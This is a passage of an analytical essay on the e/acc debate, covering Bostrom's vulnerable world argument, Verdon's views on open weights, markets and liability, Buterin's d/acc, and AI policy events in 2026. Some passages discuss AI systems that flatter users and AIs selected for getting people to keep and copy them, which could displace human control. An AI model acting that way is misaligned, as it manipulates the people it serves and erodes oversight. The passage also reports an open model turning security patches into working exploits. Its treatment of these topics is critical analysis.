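Bayeslord's example of where such reasoning leads was Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, in which Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks more than one person in a million might use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

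Deterrence fails against such people, and censorship fails once the secret is out, so Bostrom turns to policing and global governance. He illustrates such policing with the panopticon that alarmed Bayeslord. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software scans the recordings, and officers review anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

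Bostrom treats the existence of a black ball as an open question and offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of arguments for and against these powers. But he says the hypothesis gives a reason to develop them, possibly before any specific danger appears, because the system would take time to build.

Bostrom also warns of "turnkey totalitarianism" and says a world government would be a single point of failure if a bad ideology captured it. The founders make the same objection to hierarchies. Bostrom and Bayeslord both fear central power, but they disagree about whether a black ball could be worse. To win that argument, Bayeslord needed to show either that no black ball is coming or that society could survive one without a panopticon.

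### Bayeslord's case for spreading AI widely

Bayeslord attempted the second of these in the Space, after Andreessen asked about LLaMA, a language model from Meta whose weights had just leaked. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission. Bayeslord argued that a criminal who builds a powerful model gains a huge advantage if a few companies keep comparable models to themselves and everyone else has weak tools, but that this advantage shrinks if capable models spread everywhere and the rest of society adapts. Bayeslord called this "alpha dissipation", after "alpha", the investor's term for returns above the market's.

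This works when defenders can adapt about as fast as attackers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, tested a case where they may not. Its *Open-weight models* (October 2026) reports that the freely downloadable model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could respond by delivering fixes faster, which is the kind of adaptation Bayeslord had in mind. But society can't protect people against an engineered virus nearly as quickly.

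Bayeslord feared licences for computing power for the same reason. When Masad asked about regulating GPUs, the chips that run AI models, Bayeslord said people had suggested this, along with licences for training models, and called it "a massive risk for the acceleration". Chips are so hard to make that a regulator could control AI through them. Bayeslord joked about a regulator for matrix multiplication, the basic arithmetic of AI, that would leave an algorithm stuck in billion-dollar trials. Verdon feared that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, would sell only to "priesthood approved orgs".

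### Whether the opponents wanted to stop technology

In the same conversation, Bayeslord said that effective altruists were hoping for some regulation, but that "the serious people" didn't expect anyone to shut AI down. This is hard to reconcile with the label "decel", which presents opponents as enemies of progress. If Bayeslord was right, the dispute was about which rules to adopt, and views on that can differ by degrees.

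Some opponents did want to stop. The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter later that month, and Yudkowsky has called for a ban. "Decel" accurately describes his view of advanced AI but reveals little about his view of other technologies. Torres reports in Truthdig that when someone asked for a version of e/acc that excluded nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute replied that "the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer.'" Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the board crisis, called himself "basically e/acc on literally everything" except building human-level AI. Yudkowsky's institute began with the stated mission of accelerating towards AI.

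Torres calls the quarrel a "family dispute". William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, writes that if future people are well off enough, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good, and he makes a moral case for settling space. Verdon said that "EA and e/acc align on quite a few things". But the founders' label "decel" groups effective altruists with degrowth campaigners, who want rich economies to shrink.

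Torres understates the remaining disagreement. People who share a goal can still seriously disagree about whether the next step toward it is safe, and calling one side "decels" won't settle that question.

### Fridman's objection and the evidence from 2026

Fridman told Verdon that people could use either deceleration or acceleration to centralise or decentralise power. He asked whether there was room to consider AI's dangers while keeping its development diverse. Verdon replied that critics wrongly portrayed e/acc as reckless. He said that anyone who deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and that customers will choose reliable products. He added that established companies write heavy-handed regulations to shut out competitors.

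That last point describes one way slowing down can centralise power. Andreessen had made a similar point in the Space, arguing that Europe's privacy law had strengthened the large companies it was supposed to restrain. But Verdon didn't address the other half of the objection, that speeding up can centralise power too. He gave evidence for it later in the interview, when he listed Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch machine-maker ASML as weak points in the chip supply. Rapid growth in demand for chips, rather than any slowdown, had made these companies more powerful.

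Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) turns the charge of authoritarianism back on e/acc, arguing that it subordinates human dignity to a technological imperative its supporters call inevitable. The charge is too strong for a movement that wants free speech and open models. But if acceleration is the only permissible choice, voters who prefer a slower pace can't choose it.

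Verdon gave Fridman two conditions that readers can check against later events. He wanted open AI to stay "not too far" behind the leading companies, so that no single company could dominate the market. He also wanted a "separation of AI and state", because he thought an alliance between government and the largest companies could become a cartel with absolute power.

The first condition has held fairly well for models that companies have released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the average lag at about four months in the first part of the year, slightly more than in October 2025.

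Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. This is a real advantage but far from a monopoly. Mozilla also says that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

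Other measures are less comforting. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in the skills most relevant to attack and defence. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they haven't released.

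Verdon also wanted every "kid in their mom's basement" to have access, but being able to download a model doesn't mean being able to run it. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, which even at one byte per weight would fill the memory of about 34 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each.

The best open model also comes from China, which the founders used as their example of top-down control. This shows that a state can keep tight political control while its companies release powerful models to everyone. It doesn't refute the case for competition, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with one another.

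Verdon's second condition looks shakier, because a president negotiating the rules with the biggest companies is close to what Verdon feared. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and six large AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* names the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, and says that the White House was considering making the agreement legally binding.

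The accord isn't yet a cartel. Kanchwala writes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules, and other companies can still build and release models. If the White House made the audits compulsory for everyone, small developers would probably find them harder to afford than Google would, and Verdon's warning about regulation would apply more strongly.

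Verdon was right to watch for an alliance between the state and the largest AI companies, but the one that formed was among people who wanted to accelerate, not slow down. Fridman's objection had allowed for this possibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

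## Verdon's defence under his own name, and the question of a middle ground

Verdon gave his fullest defence of the divide on the Lex Fridman Podcast on 29 December 2023. He had been anonymous until four weeks earlier, and his remarks about that anonymity affect how literally to take what he wrote as Beff Jezos.

### How Forbes identified him

On 1 December 2023, Emily Baker-White's Forbes article *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* identified Verdon as Beff. Details Beff had shared about himself matched Verdon's life. A forensic analysis then compared recordings of Beff with Verdon's talks and produced a likelihood ratio of 2,954,870 in favour of a match.

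This means that the similarity between the voices was about three million times as likely if Verdon was the speaker as if someone else was. The odds that Beff was Verdon also depend on how many other people Beff could have been, so they weren't necessarily three million to one. If he could have been any of 100 million men, the recordings alone would leave about a 3% chance that he was Verdon. If the biographical details had already narrowed the field to 1,000 people, the odds would be about 3,000 to 1 in favour. Verdon himself confirmed that he was Beff.

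Forbes said naming Verdon was in the public interest because his influence was growing. Baker-White began with Verdon's admirers, including Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Altman had sparred with him jokingly on Twitter, and Musk had praised his memes.

Verdon objected strongly. He told Fridman that the reporters had gone through company filings and his private Facebook account and contacted his investors, who are the closest thing a founder has to a boss. His pseudonymous account had just passed 50,000 followers, and he asked where the line was for revealing someone's identity. He said he had been "speaking truth to power", and that the people he criticised now knew where to apply pressure.

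That is a real drawback of exposing a critic. But Beff regularly argued that large AI companies supported safety rules because they stood to gain from them, and readers who didn't know about Extropic couldn't ask whether he also stood to gain from his position. According to Best of AI's summary of the article, he had also used the persona to attract staff, investors and partners to Extropic. If so, the account and the company were less separate than he suggested.

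Verdon told Baker-White that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. He told Fridman that he had at first thought of Beff as a character, whose opinions he produced by taking his own and extrapolating them "to a bit more extreme". Over time the two merged in his mind, and people who met him told him that he really was Beff. Some of Beff's fiercest lines may therefore have started as exaggerations, but Verdon also divided people into two sides under his own name.

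### Two paths and an optimum in the middle

Verdon also told Fridman that "the options are to grow or die". He said that e/acc was neither left-wing nor right-wing but "more like up versus down", by which he meant the scale of civilisation. He called this "a new fundamental issue of our time" and described it as tech progressivism against techno-conservatism.

Fridman had some evidence of a split. He had just polled his followers on the probability that AI would kill everyone, and the answers seemed to cluster at "very likely" and "very unlikely". That suggests his followers disagree sharply about one danger of AI, but it doesn't show that they would divide the same way over nuclear power or vaccines.

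Verdon also gave an economic reason for caring about direction. He said that people cooperate far more when a system is growing than when it is shrinking and they have to decide how to split the pie. This is a good argument for growth over decline. But whether an economy grows by 2% a year or 1%, everyone can have a little more without anyone having less. Someone who would accept the slower rate for the sake of safety still wants growth.

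When Fridman raised the damage AI might do by accident, Verdon answered that the upside was unimaginably large too. He said people could either build these technologies, augment themselves and settle other planets, or choose "a hard cutoff" and never build them. He thought we owed the grander future to the people who could live in it.

Many people who worry about AI want to build it later, and a delay would lose much less of its benefit than never building it. Suppose AI would bring the same benefit every year for 10,000 years. Waiting ten years would lose a tenth of 1% of the total, so the wait is worth it if it lowers the chance of losing the whole future by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Verdon's appeal to future people is therefore a better argument for patience than for speed, and effective altruists use it that way. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has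 more reason to hurry, since some of them will die of diseases that AI might have cured.

Elsewhere in the interview, Verdon sounded much less committed to a strict two-way divide. Comparing e/acc with its rivals, he said "the real optimum is always somewhere in the middle". In his view, opinion in Silicon Valley had moved too far towards caution, and e/acc pushed the other way to restore the balance. He said the founders had "started a movement that is literally trying to polarize the tech ecosystem", so that people could then talk and find an optimum together. He also said he thought he would be a proponent of AI safety if nobody were working on it.

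Lonsdale similarly calls e/acc a "cultural counterforce" to degrowth and doom, and Asparouhova observes in The New Atlantis that it was surer of what it was against than of what it was for.

Verdon supported the idea of balance with physics, saying that systems trade off energy, which favours order, against entropy, which favours exploration. A simple case is a collection of particles that can each be in a low-energy or a high-energy state. Energy alone would put them all in the low state, and entropy alone would divide them equally. The share in the high state is actually

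1 / (1 + exp(E / kT))

where E is the energy gap and kT is, as before, the typical energy of random jostling. The share is under 1% when kT is a fifth of the gap, 27% when the two are equal, and almost 48% when kT is ten times the gap. The balance shifts smoothly as the temperature changes. If societies work like this, the right amount of constraint is a matter of degree and depends on circumstances.

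Verdon was fairly moderate about particular rules as well. Fridman read him four recommendations from a report by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. Verdon had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for it. He thought it was arbitrary to reserve a fixed share of research spending for safety, which the report put at a third. He expected independent auditors to appear without a law, because customers would want proof that a product was reliable. He didn't respond to the proposal to require safety measures when a company finds dangerous capabilities in its model. He wanted social media platforms to certify which accounts belong to humans, while letting those humans keep their pseudonyms.

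These remarks fit together if "grow or die" is a claim about the world and the polarising is a bargaining tactic. Suppose policies range from 0, a complete stop, to 10, no restraint at all, and society ends up at the average of the two loudest positions. The best policy is 6, and the cautious side argues for 2. If e/acc honestly argues for 6, society ends up at 4, so e/acc has to argue for 10 to get society to 6.

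But the cautious side can exaggerate too. If it moves to 0, society ends up at 5, and e/acc, already at 10, has no room left to push back. The tactic is also unfair to anyone who argued for 6 all along, because they look like a decel to someone at 10 even though they have the right answer.

This is probably the most charitable reading of the interview, and I think it's roughly correct. Verdon can consistently believe both that civilisation must keep growing and that the best amount of restraint is somewhere between none and total. But the second belief removes the reason for sorting people into two kinds, because people who all want growth can still want different amounts of restraint. Verdon came close to admitting this about Musk. When asked whether Musk's warnings about AI contradicted his other views, Verdon said "somewhat", because Musk opposed regulation in many areas but supported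 it for AI.

### Buterin's proposal for selective acceleration

Verdon was talking about d/acc when he said that the optimum was in the middle. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had proposed d/acc in late 2023. Verdon described it to Fridman as a fork of e/acc, using the programmer's term for a modified copy. He said it was an attempt to find "a middle ground" between e/acc on one side and effective altruism and AI safety on the other.

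In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation of his essay on d/acc's first year, Buterin (2025) argues that people should speed technology up, but favour technologies that help them defend themselves over those that help them do harm. They should also favour technologies that spread power rather than those that let a small elite decide for everyone. His examples of progress include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, the system on X through which users add corrections to posts. His main worry is superintelligent AI, which he thinks could cause a catastrophe or permanently take power away from people if developers build it in the wrong way.

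A numerical example shows how d/acc differs from e/acc. Suppose the power to attack grows by 20% a year and the power to defend by 10%. After ten years, the ratio of defence to attack will have fallen to 42% of its starting level. If everything speeds up and both rates double, it will fall to 21%. If only defence speeds up, to 20% a year, it won't fall at all. But if defence naturally grew faster than attack, speeding everything up would make people safer, and d/acc and e/acc would recommend much the same thing. So the two sides disagree partly over the factual question of whether attack or defence grows faster when nobody intervenes.

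The founders' criticism of planners gives them a reasonable objection to d/acc, that nobody can reliably predict which technologies will be defensive. Technology that cleans the air is easy to classify as defensive, but a model that finds security flaws is harder to classify because it helps whoever uses it first, whether attacker or defender.

But steering technology in this way doesn't require a central planner. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, interviewed Buterin and advertised a programme for people who wanted to start defensive technology companies. The programme offered them a stipend for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their companies. An effective altruist organisation was recruiting for a form of acceleration, and private investors were choosing which technologies to accelerate.

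Verdon and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast from the venture capital firm that Andreessen co-founded. The programme's description summarises e/acc as "go faster, progress is the only path forward" and d/acc as the view that we must accelerate carefully or risk losing control. Coinlive reports that Buterin said he wasn't against artificial general intelligence but thought it would be safer for it to arrive in eight years than in four, which is clearly not a call to abandon technology.

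### Whether the market will be cautious

When Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground between a cutoff and "all systems go", Verdon replied that "the market will exhibit caution". He said companies and consumers act out of self-interest and won't put capital into things that have "negative utility to them". In his view, buyers and investors would find the middle ground without a regulator.

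The weak point is the phrase "to them". Suppose an AI product costs $3 to make, sells for $6 and is worth $10 to the buyer, but causes an average of $8 in harm to other people. The buyer gains $4 and the seller gains $3, so they trade, although society as a whole loses $1. If the seller has to pay for the harm, its costs rise to $11, more than any buyer would pay, and the product leaves the market. Verdon's account therefore depends heavily on liability, which legislatures and courts provide.

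Liability also has a limit. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs a 1% risk of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $500,000, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Liability also couldn't be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

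Fridman also objected that markets suffer from poor information and manipulation. Verdon answered that this was why people needed free speech and free information. These help buyers discover that a product is bad for them, but a buyer can know that a product harms strangers and still not mind.

Markets also give more say to people with more money, which Verdon regarded as a strength. Fortune reported his remark that billionaires are "kind of proof-of-stake voting". Proof of stake is a way of running a cryptocurrency in which people's influence depends on how many coins they hold. Verdon meant that people who have invested well have earned the right to invest more. But this gives someone with $100 billion as much say as a million people with $100,000 each, which is odd for a movement whose great fear is that a few people will control AI.

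Character.AI, which offered chatbot companions, provides a test. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion. It faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users and announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In December it announced that a buyer had bid over $32 million for its platform.

The lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but the case fits part of what Verdon said. Families could sue, and the winning bid for the platform was a small fraction of the company's former value. But if the allegations in the lawsuits are right, children were harmed most, and the market's caution came only after the deaths, later than many parents would have wanted.

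Verdon could say that the market will usually have time to learn, because he didn't expect AI to improve in a sudden leap. He told Fridman that AI's growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic. Suppose an AI's ability, x, starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50% a year. Under exponential growth, x increases at a rate of 0.5x and reaches about 2.6 after 1.9 years. Under hyperbolic growth, x increases at a rate of 0.5x², reaches 20 in the same time, and becomes infinite after two years. Verdon thought that physical limits and the cost of gathering data from nature ruled out hyperbolic growth.

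He may be right, but exponential growth can also be very fast. If a lawsuit over a model takes three years and Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months holds, models will be handling tasks more than 90 times as long by the time the court rules.

### Hendrycks's argument and the comparison with dogs

Fridman also asked Verdon about an argument from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks agrees with the founders that AI development resembles evolution, but considers this dangerous because natural selection would favour AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. He argues that if a company can make more money by handing decisions to AI, its rivals have to do the same or lose business. The systems that spread will then be those best at getting people to keep and copy them, and these won't necessarily be good for people.

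Verdon replied that people control the selection, because companies keep running the AI models that customers find useful. He compared this to people turning wolves into dogs, which he told Fridman were "very aligned", and said he expected something similar for AI. He also said that humans combined with AI would be very powerful, and that it wasn't clear to him that AI alone would beat the combination.

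The comparison is good up to a point. People have bred animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics, and nobody needs to understand every part of a neural network to notice that it gives bad answers. But people have also bred fighting dogs, which are useful to their owners and dangerous to the neighbours. And breeders can select only for traits they can see. If customers can't tell a chatbot that helps them from one that flatters them, they may well choose the one that flatters them.

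The bigger difference is that dogs never became better than people at choosing which dogs to breed. Hendrycks's argument is about what happens as AI systems make more and more of the decisions, including which AI systems to build and buy. In his reply, Verdon explains why AI is useful to people while they are the customers, but not why they would remain the customers.

He did suggest one reason. He said companies are already superintelligences made of people and technology, and that economic exchange keeps them aligned with everyone else. But companies need workers and customers, which gives people bargaining power. An economy made up mostly of AI systems might need people much less, just as most farmers no longer found horses worth feeding after the tractor arrived, even though horses could still pull things.

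### The two camps in 2026

There is little sign that Verdon has dropped the divide since 2023. Hsu's July 2026 interview with him has chapters called "Accelerate or Die", "Doomers Power Centralization" and "Pause Debate". Chapter titles are weak evidence of his views, and an interviewer may choose them for effect, but these suggest continuity more than a change of view.

The people around Verdon have become harder to sort into accelerationists and decelerationists. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the leading laboratories to improve their models more slowly. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Musk quickly co-signed, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and that the Trump White House pushed back. Ben Goertzel, a veteran AGI researcher, doesn't fit either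 camp. He thinks Yudkowsky's prediction that superhuman AI would kill everyone is "extremely incorrect", but also calls Amodei's proposal dubious.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, but a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

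This makes Altman and Brockman decels by the founders' definition, since they want to hold back the technology that e/acc cares about most. But they also run one of the companies that have done most to speed it up. A label that covers both them and a degrowth campaigner doesn't help predict what the people it describes will do.

Verdon's suspicion of rules written by established companies is a more useful basis for examining the proposal, since it came from OpenAI. But a limit on how capable models can be restrains the leading developers first. If open models are four months behind and the leaders have to wait six months at that limit, the open models can catch up, which is what Verdon wanted.

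The safeguards required at the limit matter more. If "adequate safeguards" means controls that only a company running its own model can guarantee, open models could never pass, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the controls. Only the largest companies would then continue, and Verdon would have good reason to object. If open developers could also meet the requirement, he would have much less reason to object, even though the proposal would slow AI down.
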